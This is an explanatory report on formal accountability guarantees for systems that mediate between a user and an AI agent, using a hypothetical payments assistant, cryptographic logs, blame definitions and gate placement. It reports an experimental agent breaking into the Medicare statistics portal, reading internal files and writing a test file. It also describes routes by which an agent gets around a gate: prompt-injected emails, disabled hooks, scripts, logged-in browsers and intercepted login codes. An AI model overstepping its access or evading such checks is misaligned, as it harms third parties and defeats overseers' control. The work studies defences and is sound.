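# Formal accountability guarantees from a system that mediates between a person and an AI agent

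## The system between a person and an AI agent, and what the person needs from it

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as answering mail, booking travel or paying bills. A language model can only take in text and produce text, so other software has to pass it the person's request, read its output and turn that into a payment or an email. Everything the agent does to the outside world should go through this software, called the mediator, so it is the natural place to set limits and keep records. A formal accountability guarantee is a precise promise about what the mediator will allow and what evidence it will leave, together with a proof that the promise holds under openly stated assumptions.

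### One instruction, from Maya to the bank

Maya, a hypothetical user, has an assistant that reads her mail and pays her invoices. She is the principal, the person the agent acts for and to whom any guarantee is made. The company that sells her the assistant is the operator because it runs the mediator on its own servers. If Maya ran the same software on her own computer, she would be both principal and operator. Her mailbox and bank are outside tools, services that the mediator can call for her.

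Maya writes, "Pay the stationery supplier's invoices as they come in." The mediator stores the sentence, adds a description of the available tools and sends both to the model as text. The model returns a structured request to search the mailbox. The mediator runs the search and sends back the results. After another round or two, the model returns a request to pay £120 to a particular account with a particular reference. No money has moved yet, because the request is only text. One part of the mediator, the gate, compares the request with Maya's limits and allows it, refuses it or holds it for her decision. If the gate allows it, the mediator sends the order to the bank using a credential that the model never receives, and the bank transfers the money.

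That movement of money is an effect, meaning a change outside the mediator. The full sequence from Maya's sentence to the bank's confirmation is a run. The mediator records the run as it happens, and an auditor reads the record if something later looks wrong. The auditor might be Maya's accountant, an investigator at the bank, or a program that replays the record to check it against the rules.

Maya's grant, her statement of what the assistant may do, has few terms. The assistant may pay any one payee at most £500 a day. A single payment above £200 needs her approval. It must stop when she revokes its access. One day brings the following payments:

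| Payee | Amount | Payee's total that day | Maya's approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationery supplier | £120 | £120 | not needed | paid |
| Stationery supplier | £180 | £300 | not needed | paid |
| Stationery supplier | £240 | would be £540 | needed | proposed |
| Another supplier | £450 | £450 | given | paid into a fraudster's account |

The £240 proposal exceeds both money limits. It is above £200, so Maya has to approve it, and it would take the supplier's total £40 over the daily cap, so she would also have to raise the cap. Software can detect that the payment would exceed the cap only if it has kept track of the two earlier payments. The £450 payment breaks no limit, since Maya approved it and the sum was under the cap, but a fraudster had changed the account number on the invoice.

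### Why the guarantee leaves the model out

Nobody knows how to guarantee that the model itself will never propose a payment Maya would not want, though she might prefer such a guarantee. The mediator normally chooses each piece of the model's text by a weighted random draw, so the same mailbox can lead to different requests on different days. An operator can switch the randomness off, but the model's behaviour still depends on billions of learned numbers, and there is no method for deriving from them what it will do with every email that might arrive. A proof also needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and "pays only the invoices Maya really owes" has no mathematical definition. Strangers also write much of the input. A supplier's email can contain a sentence that reads like an instruction to the assistant, and the model may follow it.

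Training and testing help, and Maya benefits a lot from a model that rarely proposes a bad payment. But a low error rate on last month's mail does little to protect her from a fraudster who is writing next week's mail to find a case the model gets wrong.

The system instead guarantees that no payment above £200 leaves without Maya's approval, whatever text the model produces. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a single-author preprint on security incidents with agents from three AI companies, Raftari (2026) similarly argues that the model is one component of a larger system, and that a scope in natural language does not constrain a running program until someone translates it into identities, network routes, permissions and executable policy. For example, "at most £500 a day" is only a request to the model unless the gate's code enforces it. When the code does enforce such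 limits, the model can be left out of the trusted base, which is the set of components that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold.

This kind of guarantee doesn't cover how well the assistant does its job. A mediator that refused every payment would keep within all of Maya's limits, but her suppliers would not be paid.

### What was missing at the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It did not intend to release the model. According to a company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI meant its models to answer such questions from published statistics, but the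 model had difficulty finding the figure.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). It found it could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings and to write a small test file.

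OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The company found it in a review of old runs, which it had begun after its agents broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

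The government's own systems had raised no alarm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed before a parliamentary committee that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

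OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company's models accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to". That judgment is correct, but it was made after the fact. In June the restriction to published statistics was an expectation that the software around the model evidently did not enforce. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and serves web pages from stored copies, which is the kind of translation into network routes that Raftari has in mind.

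OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this almost word for word. Ten days later, according to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. There may be an innocent reason for the difference, since the review was still going on. Services Australia searched its own server logs to check that the activity had stopped where the email said it had, but it depended on OpenAI for the agent's side of the run. OpenAI offered supporting evidence from its own files.

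OpenAI did have files, or it could not have found the incident, but reading them is expensive. Information Age reports that the company's wider search for such incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data, with AI models doing part of the reading on around 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

Services Australia needed much the same answers that Maya would need about her £450: what the agent did, on whose authority, and how anyone could check the reply. The cases differ in that OpenAI both set the task and ran the system, and Services Australia, the party with the grievance, was an outsider to whom nobody had promised anything.

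### Accountability and its neighbours

Scholars do not agree on what accountability is. Cranefield and Oren, in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), mention a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. They do find a common core, in which one party gives an account of its conduct to another with a legitimate claim to hear it. The second party questions the account and then reaches a judgment, which may bring a sanction or a remedy such as compensation. In the Medicare case, the account began with the email of 10 September. Public questioning reached a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where Kwon opened with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), but there has been no judgment yet.

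Designers cannot know what to log until they have settled who receives the account. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) requires this recipient, the principal, to be a person or a legal entity, because a principal without legal standing would cut the link to society and the courts. The paper's example is the self-driving Uber car that hit a pedestrian in 2018. The principal could have been Uber, the safety driver or a regulator, and each sets different norms. In Maya's case, the principal is Maya.

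There is more disagreement about who gives the account. Kacianka and colleagues hold that a machine with enough autonomy can itself be accountable, and Cranefield and Oren ask what software would need to give accounts and demand them from others. Maya only needs to be able to check conduct against her grant and assign responsibility for a breach to somebody, whether the operator, the bank, a supplier or herself. Neither requires her to decide whether a language model can bear blame.

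Alignment is a different property, which concerns whether a model's behaviour fits what people want from it. A well-aligned model could pay every invoice correctly for a year and still leave Maya with no evidence to show a supplier who claims he never got his money. A system can also block a badly aligned model's worst proposals and keep good evidence of the rest.

Monitoring means watching an agent at work and raising an alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff for urgent review. That could have saved weeks, but the alert would have gone only to OpenAI, and Services Australia would still have had to wait for the company to pass the news on.

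Explanation is closer, and Kacianka and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as the "account" in accountability. But if Maya asks the assistant why it paid the £450, the model produces more text, and she has no better grounds for relying on that text than on the original proposal. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on Day and Klein, contrast the elected officials of ancient Athens, who had to justify their conduct to an assembly ten times a year, with the steward of an estate, whose books an auditor checked against clear standards. Maya needs books like the steward's rather than a persuasive story like the official's. Specifically, she needs six guarantees about the books and the agent's conduct: authorisation, recording, tamper evidence, attribution, no false blame and revocation.

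### Hashes, signatures and proofs

A mediator can exist with few or none of these guarantees. *The user-agency substrate (brief)* (2026) describes an early one, with fewer than 50 users, that sits between individuals and the models of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its server already keeps the identities of different agents separate, but signed software releases and an outside audit are planned but not yet done. The page describes its hopes for more auditable, user-controlled memory as "design goals, not guarantees". Turning such goals into guarantees takes tools from cryptography and logic.

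A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a public procedure computes from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same string, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash under the procedures now in common use. If the mediator computes the hash of its entry for the £180 payment and Maya keeps a copy, she can detect a later change to the record. If someone changes £180 to £80, the hash of the altered entry will not match her copy. The check works only if the forger cannot replace Maya's copy. It also does not show whether the original entry was true, because the mediator can compute the hash of a false entry in the same way.

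A digital signature connects data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a linked public key with everyone else. The private key produces a signature for one particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message and no other. If Maya's phone signs her approval of the £450 invoice, the operator cannot later pass it off as approval of a £950 one, and Maya will find it hard to deny that her key approved the payment. A signature cannot show whether she looked at the account number, so her approval of the altered invoice would still pass the check.

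A formal proof is a chain of steps from explicit assumptions to a conclusion, in which a rule of logic permits each step, so that a computer can check the whole chain. Maya's daily cap gives a small example. Write T for the amount a payee has received so far today, and assume the following:

1. Every payment goes through the gate, which handles one proposal at a time.
2. The gate's figure for T is correct, and it starts each day at zero.
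3. The gate releases a payment of amount p only if T + p ≤ 500, and then replaces T with T + p.

At the start of the day T is 0, which is within the cap. If T is within the cap before a proposal, it is also within the cap afterwards, because the gate either refuses the payment and leaves T unchanged, or releases it and raises T to at most 500. Applying this to each proposal in turn shows, by induction, that no payee ever receives more than £500 in a day. With £300 already paid, the gate refuses the £240 proposal because it would bring the total to £540.

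This argument doesn't depend on the model, so if its assumptions are true, its conclusion holds whatever the model outputs. If the assistant can also reach the bank through a browser window where Maya is logged in, the first assumption is false. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to Maya's bank account.

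## Stating accountability as a property that can be proved

The proof about Maya's daily cap dealt only with sums of money. A proof about blame also needs a mathematical description of who might misbehave, what evidence they leave and what an auditor may conclude from it. Cryptographers worked out much of this for electronic voting. Like Maya, a voter relies on computers run by the people who could have cheated her.

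*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine whether an agent complied with the rules and who is responsible if it did not. It defines auditability as the system property that makes this possible, and auditing as the work of reconstructing what happened from trustworthy evidence. Maya's guarantee has to cover the auditor's conclusions as well as the evidence, since good evidence is little use to her if the auditor is free to conclude anything from it.

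### True verdicts that are precise enough

Many later papers build on or dispute a definition from *Accountability* by Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010). In their model, each party has a program it should follow. An adversary controls some of the parties and can make them do anything a computer could do in a reasonable time. A judge, here called the auditor, examines the evidence and issues a verdict. The complaint and the verdict count as part of the run.

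A verdict consists of claims of the form dis(a), meaning "party a misbehaved", joined by "and" or "or". A party misbehaves if it does not follow its program, whether because of a programming error or fraud.

The definition makes two demands on the auditor. Fairness means that every verdict is true, except with a probability small enough to ignore. Completeness means that whenever a run breaks the goal, the auditor issues a verdict that is precise enough. The designer says how precise by writing accountability constraints, which Küsters and Müller (2017), in *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems*, give in this form:

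α ⇒ ψ₁ | ψ₂ | … | ψₖ

Here α is a set of runs in which something went wrong, and each ψ is a verdict. In every run in α, the auditor must issue a verdict that logically implies at least one of the ψs. The auditor may claim more, but fairness requires the extra claims to be true too.

The upright bar differs from an "or" inside a verdict. For an unauthorised payment, the constraint "dis(operator) | dis(bank)" requires the auditor to name either the operator or the bank, though the choice can vary from run to run. The constraint "dis(operator) or dis(bank)" lets the auditor report only that one of the two misbehaved, so Maya would not know which one to claim a refund from. Küsters and Müller therefore want constraints to provide at least individual accountability, where every permitted verdict singles out at least one misbehaving party.

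Küsters and colleagues proved that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. The auditor only accepts or rejects the run, and must rarely accept one that broke the goal. A rejection amounts to a verdict that at least one party misbehaved, without identifying which. If Maya can see that her bank statement does not match her grants, she has verifiability, but she still doesn't know which party to hold responsible.

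Even detection is rarely certain, because people do not check everything. The definition allows for this with a tolerance δ, which bounds the probability that the auditor fails to meet a constraint. Suppose Maya is the only check on her statement, and she compares each payment with her grants with probability 0.1, in a way the operator cannot predict. She misses a single unauthorised payment with probability 0.9, and misses all of twenty with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The tolerance is therefore about 0.12 for the goal "fewer than twenty unauthorised payments", but 0.9 for the goal "no unauthorised payments". Küsters and Müller describe elections in the same way, by the number of votes someone could alter and the chance that nobody notices.

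Küsters and colleagues applied the definition to protocols for signing contracts, voting and auctions. They found one protocol unusable in practice and proposed a repair. However, *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) points out that the method takes the list of constraints as given and complete. If the designer forgets a kind of failure, the auditor is not required to blame anyone for it.

### Working out who caused the violation

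Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, derive the correct verdict from the goal itself. They do not ask the auditor to find everyone who departed from their program, which would be impossible when parties can talk in private. The auditor has to find those whose departure caused the violation. A group S is a cause if it meets three conditions:

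1. The violation happened, and the members of S did deviate.
2. The same violation would still have happened if every deviating party outside S had behaved honestly.
3. No smaller group within S meets the other two conditions.

Suppose A and B each hold half of a secret, and neither half is useful alone. If they pool the halves and publish the secret, the verdict is {{A, B}}, which means one joint cause. If each leaks a secret of their own, the verdict is {{A}, {B}}, which means two independent causes. Formally, if a run r violates the goal, the correct verdict is the collection of all minimal sets S for which some related run r′ also violates the goal with exactly the parties in S dishonest. If r satisfies the goal, the verdict is empty.

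Who gets blamed depends on which runs count as related. Künnemann and colleagues imagine a hospital where a doctor can open another doctor's patient file in two ways, by signing a request alone or by signing one that the chief of medicine also approves. A doctor and the chief collude to open a file improperly by the second route. If every run with fewer dishonest parties counts as related, only the doctor is blamed, because she could have used the first route by herself. If related runs must take the same path through the hospital's trusted software, the doctor and the chief are blamed jointly. Criminal lawyers face the same problem when a victim is poisoned and then shot dead before the poison works. He would have died without the shot, so they ask what caused his death by shooting, not just what caused his death. Researchers on causality have not agreed on one relation, so the designer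 must choose one and defend the choice.

This definition is useful because a computer can check whether a protocol meets it. Künnemann and colleagues proved that the definition breaks down into ordinary statements about runs. Each of their case studies required between 7 and 31 of these statements, and existing tools settled most of them within tenths of a second. They verified Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. They also proposed two repairs to Accountable Algorithms, a protocol for checking computations that public authorities perform, and obtained machine-checked proofs that both repairs work.

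Morio and Künnemann (2020), in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, extended the method to any number of participants and built it into Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for violations. In an example from the Tamarin manual, a manager acting alone can leak customer data, while ordinary employees can do so only in pairs. The user writes one pattern for each kind of leak, and the tool generates 13 checks from them. One check fails if data can leak without matching either pattern, leaving nobody to blame. Another fails if an honest person can be blamed under one of the patterns.

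Few people use these methods. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) reviewed 53 recent studies that used Tamarin or a similar tool, ProVerif. Among the verified properties, it counted 38 occurrences of authentication and 7 of accountability. It suggests that the extra work of modelling the evidence and the judge, as well as the messages, may put people off.

The automated method also assumes that one adversary controls all the dishonest parties. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021) showed in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* that if parties can deviate separately, no protocol can in general identify everyone who misbehaved. For example, a corrupt operator might steal from Maya only after a supplier sends a private signal. The supplier is then part of the cause, but the auditor never sees the signal. The paper's solution disregards dependencies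 that the deviating parties create among themselves. Everyone the auditor names did deviate, but the auditor may miss an accomplice such as the supplier. This could still be acceptable to Maya, because a named operator can refund her.

The same paper criticises hand-written constraints as incomplete or unfair when parties misbehave jointly, unless the constraints in effect spell out the whole procedure for assigning blame. This criticism matters most when many parties could misbehave in many combinations. A mediator serving one person involves only a few parties, and a short constraint has the advantage that Maya's lawyer can read it.

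### PeerReview and the correct node's defence

PeerReview, a system by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel for networks of cooperating computers, offers a simpler pair of guarantees. Each computer, or node, signs its messages and keeps them in a tamper-evident log, which other nodes audit as witnesses. According to *AUDITA* (2026), a preprint on auditing groups of AI agents, the evidence irrefutably links every detected fault to a faulty node, and a correct node can always defend itself against a false accusation.

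These guarantees resemble completeness and fairness, but PeerReview treats any visible departure from the program as a fault, even a harmless one, and it has to observe all communication. That is reasonable when one organisation wants its own machines to follow a specification, but unrealistic among parties who may be colluding because, as Künnemann and colleagues note in the 2021 paper, a web server cannot detect whether two of its clients are communicating elsewhere.

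Maya's case partly resembles each of these. Orders to the bank travel along a known route, and both ends can sign and keep them, but a conversation between the operator and a supplier leaves no signed record. The protection for correct nodes applies well here, because an honest party can defend itself with its own copies of signed messages, without seeing anyone else's. *AUDITA* claims to extend that protection beyond protocol violations to degrees of responsibility.

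### Six guarantees for a mediator

*Right to History*, a 2026 preprint that proposes its own mediator, asks how people can know what an agent did, prove it to third parties and verify that the agent stayed within authorised bounds. Authorisation, recording and tamper evidence address those questions. Maya also needs to know who is responsible if the answer is bad, be safe from blame, and be able to stop the assistant.

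In the definitions below, "every run" means every run possible when the trusted parties follow their programs and the adversary controls everything else, including the model's output and emails from strangers. Payments Maya makes herself do not count as effects.

> Authorisation: for every run r and every effect e in r, there is a grant g such that e names g, the principal issued g before e, and e meets the terms of g, given everything that happened in r before e.

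The assistant does only what Maya has allowed. Because the property refers to earlier events, it covers running totals such as the daily cap and prevents the operator from reusing an approval given for a single payment.

> Recording means that for every run r and every effect e in r, the record contains an entry, written before e, that describes e and the grant it names, and no other effect in r shares that entry.

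Every payment must have its own line in the books before the money moves. The rule against two payments sharing a line comes from what Küsters and Müller call a clash attack on electronic voting. Dishonest voting machines give identical ballots to two people who chose the same candidate, and the authorities publish one ballot and replace the other with a vote for someone else. Both voters find the published ballot and assume it is theirs. Similarly, a mediator could pay the stationer £120 twice and write one line, and each payment would look properly recorded if Maya checked it separately. The definition allows entries for payments that never took place. A designer who wants to exclude those must also require that every entry reporting a completed effect matches a real one.

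> A system provides tamper evidence if, in every run, the auditor's check rejects any version of the record that alters or omits an entry covered by a seal the auditor already holds, no matter who presents that version.

A seal is a hash or signature that reveals later changes to the entries it covers. The auditor will notice if anyone changes a sealed entry, but may not notice changes to entries made since the last seal.

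Attribution requires that, for every run that breaks authorisation, recording or revocation and in which someone complains, there is a party a such that the auditor issues, by an agreed deadline, a verdict that implies dis(a).

If something goes wrong and Maya complains, she gets at least one name.

> No false blame means that, for every run r, the auditor's verdict is true in r. In particular, for every party a, including the principal, if the verdict implies dis(a), then a misbehaved in r.

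Nobody who followed the rules gets the blame, whatever the others do.

> Revocation means that for every run r and every grant g, if the principal revokes g at time t, no effect that names g occurs in r after time t + d.

The assistant stops within a stated delay d, perhaps ten seconds, after Maya revokes its access. The delay includes the time her message takes to reach the gate, so the guarantee needs an assumption about how quickly the network delivers messages. Stopping the assistant doesn't bring back money that has already gone.

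Authorisation, recording and revocation are properties of a single run, so someone could check whether a run satisfied them from its full history alone. They are also safety properties, which means that every violation is visible at some finite point in the run, such as when an unauthorised payment leaves. Tamper evidence is also a property of a single run, allowing for the negligible chance that a forger finds two records with the same hash.

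Attribution and no false blame are harder to classify. Someone with the full history, including who deviated, could check the verdict in a single run. This requires the deadline, because without it a silent auditor could still answer later, and no finite part of the run would show a failure. But the auditor sees only the evidence, so must give the same verdict in any two runs that leave the same evidence. The designer therefore has to compare runs to find out whether an auditor can satisfy both properties. Under the causal definition, even the correct verdict depends on what happens in other runs.

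Promising attribution alone would be a mistake, because an auditor that blamed everyone after every complaint would satisfy it. False blame also happens in practice when the auditor is a language model. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested such an auditor on reports from a chain of agents. When an agent raised a false alarm and nothing had gone wrong, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of episodes in one set of tests and 62.6% in another.

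Maya needs this protection as much as the companies do. If the operator's software wrongly sends £300 to a stranger, the operator may have to refund it. But if the record shows that Maya allowed the payment, she bears the loss. The operator keeps the record, so it could avoid the refund by adding one false line about her approval.

### A payment with no grant behind it

Suppose such a £300 payment appears on Maya's bank statement, and she complains that she never allowed it. The operator and the bank could each be at fault, so the constraint is:

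payment without a grant ⇒ dis(operator) | dis(bank)

The model is missing from the constraint because it has no program to follow. Assume that the mediator must sign every order, and that the bank must pay only on a signed order and keep a copy. The strongest verdict the auditor can safely give then depends on the evidence and on whether the auditor trusts the mediator:

| Evidence | Mediator trusted | Mediator not trusted |
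|---|---|---|
| No grant in the record, no signed order at the bank | bank | bank |
| No grant in the record, signed order at the bank | cannot happen | operator |
| Unsigned grant in the record, signed order at the bank | Maya | operator or Maya |
| Grant with Maya's signature, signed order at the bank | Maya | Maya |

A verdict against Maya means that she allowed the payment and her complaint was false. An auditor who trusts the mediator assumes that it sends no order without a grant and records every grant correctly, and so never blames the operator. If the operator has in fact invented an unsigned grant, the auditor blames Maya for the operator's theft.

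Without that trust, the auditor cannot settle the case of the unsigned grant. In one possible run, the operator invented the grant and Maya is telling the truth. In another, Maya gave the grant and is denying it to get her money back. The record, the bank's copy and Maya's complaint are identical in both runs, so any method of analyzing them must give the same verdict in both. If the auditor names either party, that verdict will be false in one of the runs. The auditor can truthfully say only that one of them misbehaved, which fails the constraint.

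The same problem arises in voting. *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020) notes that an accountability result for Helios, an online voting system, does not guarantee a clear verdict when a voter claims that the system recorded her ballot incorrectly. Küsters and colleagues also proposed a version of accountability that avoids unclear verdicts by ignoring voters' claims that they never received a required confirmation. This protects honest authorities from false complaints, but if the auditor ignored every complaint that Maya could not prove, the operator would win all such disputes.

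If Maya's phone must sign each grant, the operator cannot forge one, and an unsigned grant in the record is evidence against the operator.

### What a complete statement names

"Every action is attributable" is too vague to prove or refute. A complete statement specifies the parties, the adversary, the assumptions, the goal and the auditor. For payments from Maya's account, it could be written as follows.

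The parties are Maya, the operator and the bank. The adversary chooses everything the model outputs and every email that arrives, and may control any of the three parties. The assumptions are that nobody can forge a signature, that honest parties keep their keys private and their documents safe, and that requests from the auditor reach them. The goal is that every payment the assistant makes has a grant behind it. The auditor is anyone who honestly follows this procedure after a complaint from Maya:

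1. Ask the bank for an order for the payment, signed with the mediator's key. If the bank has none, name the bank.
2. Otherwise, ask the operator for a grant that covers the payment, signed with Maya's key. If the operator has none, name the operator.
3. Otherwise, find that Maya's complaint was false.

The claim is that the auditor always names a party when Maya complains about a payment that no grant covers, and never names an innocent one. If there was no grant, the operator cannot produce one with Maya's signature, so the auditor names either the bank or the operator. An honest bank can always produce the signed order, and an honest operator can always produce the signed grant, so whichever of them the auditor names misbehaved. Maya loses only if a grant with her signature covers the payment, and an honest Maya would not have complained about such a payment.

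This argument holds even if the mediator misbehaves. Preventing the payment does depend on the mediator, since a corrupt operator can still sign an order and send it. The proof also covers only this one arrangement as a whole. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, note that the established general frameworks for accountability proofs don't support modular analysis, in which an analyst proves something about one component and reuses the result in a larger system. Their own framework is meant to make that possible, which would help an operator replace the gate without redoing the whole proof.

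The claim does not cover the £450 payment to the fraudster, because Maya's approval created a grant that authorised it. The fraudster is not one of the parties, so the auditor cannot give a verdict against him.

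## Choosing what to trust and making every action pass through the mediator

The proof about Maya's daily cap assumes that every payment goes through the gate. Engineers have had a standard way to judge that assumption since 1972, when a panel advising the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user who already had access and could write programs. Maya's assistant creates a similar problem because it has legitimate access to her money and may act on instructions in a fraudster's email.

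### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it, since anyone who could change the check could switch it off.
2. It always runs. If some programs can skip it, they become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable.
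3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates the third requirement with being able to prove the mechanism correct. Engineers now call the second requirement "complete mediation."

Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that protection suspended. With 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the operating system was far too large to verify as the monitor itself, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson added that even a failed break-in would have proved little, because testing cannot show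 that no flaws remain.

Comparing T + p with 500 takes a few lines of code, so that part of Maya's gate is easy to verify. But any other software that can pay from her account without making that comparison becomes part of the trusted base. If the language model can influence what that software does, the model becomes part of the trusted base too.

### One payment around the gate

Suppose a fraudster's email persuades the assistant to send him £300 through a browser window where Maya is logged in to her bank.

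Nothing checked the payment against Maya's grant. The seals on the record still work, but the record has no entry for the payment. If Maya revokes the assistant's access, the gate receives her message, but the browser stays logged in.

The bypass also weakens the check on payments that do go through the gate. The gate still has a total of zero for the fraudster, so it would release another £500 to him that day.

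The auditor also wrongly blames the bank. After Maya complains, the bank has no signed order to show the auditor, because it saw only an ordinary login by Maya.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, make this dependence explicit. Their preprint considers an agent that keeps learning after deployment but cannot write to its gate or to the limits the gate enforces. Over a run with n checks, they prove that

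Pr(some effect exceeds the agent's authority) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

Here δ_A(n) bounds the chance that the gate misjudges what an action will do. The term δ_hash covers the substitution of a different policy behind the same hash, and δ_impl covers effects that bypass the gate through an implementation flaw. What the agent learns cannot raise the bound, even if what it learns is wrong. But the theorem does not give a value for δ_impl. If an open browser window makes δ_impl equal to 1, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out.

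### Three places for the gate

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers, Chu (2026) warns that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack routed through another. The location of the gate therefore decides which payments it can stop. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification by an independent researcher, compares the main options along these lines:

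| Placement | What the gate sees | What it misses | How an agent could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the agent software | Maya's request, the conversation, and each tool call | tools that nobody connected to the hook | call a tool directly or disable the hook |
| Proxy in front of the tools | the tool, payee and amount | local files, shell commands and direct connections | reach the bank by another route |
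| The operating system's input and output | file and network operations, including those of scripts | the purpose of an operation, and encrypted contents unless it can decrypt them | exploit a flaw in the operating system or run outside it |

A hook has the most context but is the easiest to bypass. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that MCP does not require the agent software to run a safety check before it calls a tool, and that one line of code can disable a check running in the same process as that software. Proving the hook correct does not prevent such a bypass. *Agenra* (2026) describes a hook with a verified core, but the hook does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so the paper's formal results have to assume that all relevant effects pass through the points it models.

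A proxy is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards the permitted ones. It suits Maya's limits well because a call to the payment tool includes the payee and the amount. The proxy may not have her original request unless the agent software passes it on. A script that the assistant writes and runs can also bypass the proxy and connect to the bank directly.

The operating system can catch the script because programs open files and network connections through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's core, the kernel. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts these requests before the kernel carries them out, and *ActPlane* (2026) applies its rules to any further programs the agent starts. A check at this level also works even when an action's name is misleading. When Qin and colleagues tried 32 attacks on their own gate, a version that checked an action's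 name and stated intent let 75% through, while one that traced the path a program actually opened let none through.

However, system calls don't show what a payment is for. Kernel monitoring may detect an encrypted connection to the bank but not whether the payment is £24 or £240. *AgentSight* (2025) recovers some of the meaning by intercepting encrypted traffic along with system calls, but it is an observation tool. Errico recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop for a gate that interprets the actions.

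*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, combines the two. It puts the whole agent inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A firewall redirects all outgoing traffic to a proxy, which decrypts it. A payment therefore reaches the gate as the same kind of network request whether the agent orders it through a tool call or a script. The design is meant to guarantee that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes the gate, that none becomes irreversible before the gate releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside.

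These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile, as long as the virtual machine has no other way out and the host computer and the gate work correctly. The agent also has to reach its language model over the network, so Hempel and colleagues assume that the model's provider does not collude with an attacker. They also assume that the trusted base is small, but it includes the host's operating system, which today has millions of lines of code. It therefore does worse on Anderson's third requirement than GCOS III did.

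KAIROS's developers measured an added delay of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. They also report that successful attacks on a standard benchmark fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. The benchmark simulates its tools in memory, so they replaced the virtual machine boundary with an adapter. The benchmark result therefore measures how well KAIROS chooses which effects to release, but not whether an agent could escape the virtual machine.

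### Taking away the keys and the routes

The agent cannot avoid a gate if it has no other way to cause the effect. For Maya's payments, the mediator must be the agent's only means of access to a credential the bank would accept, and the gate must be its only network route to the bank.

*Mandato* (2026) removes the agent's credential. It places a proxy between agents and tools, and the tool servers accept connections only from a party that can prove it is the proxy. An agent that finds a server's address still can't use the server.

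*Stop Means Stop* (2026) puts the process that runs the tools into a group for which the kernel refuses every network destination except the gate. If the process tries to connect to the bank, the kernel returns an error. The paper also describes an alternative, a program that scans the source code for calls that skip the gate. The scan misses calls that the software assembles while running and any calls inside third-party libraries, so it helps more against accidents than against attacks.

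The paper assumes that every effect reaches the gate, and says that this depends on how the system is deployed and is not proved. An operator therefore has to look for overlooked routes around the gate, some of which are indirect. For example, if Maya's bank emails her login codes, an assistant that reads her mail can obtain a credential nobody meant to give it. Blocking the assistant's direct access to the bank would not be enough if another tool, such as a remote browser, could use the code. The mediator would have to hide such emails from the assistant, or Maya would have to receive the codes elsewhere.

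### PunkGo, a mediator that keeps a log

PunkGo, the mediator that *Right to History* proposes, runs on the user's own computer. Its central program is called a kernel, but it is an ordinary program running on top of the operating system. The February 2026 preprint states its trust assumptions clearly:

1. The PunkGo kernel's code does what the paper describes.
2. The processor and storage work correctly.
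3. The agent is untrusted and may output anything.
4. Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

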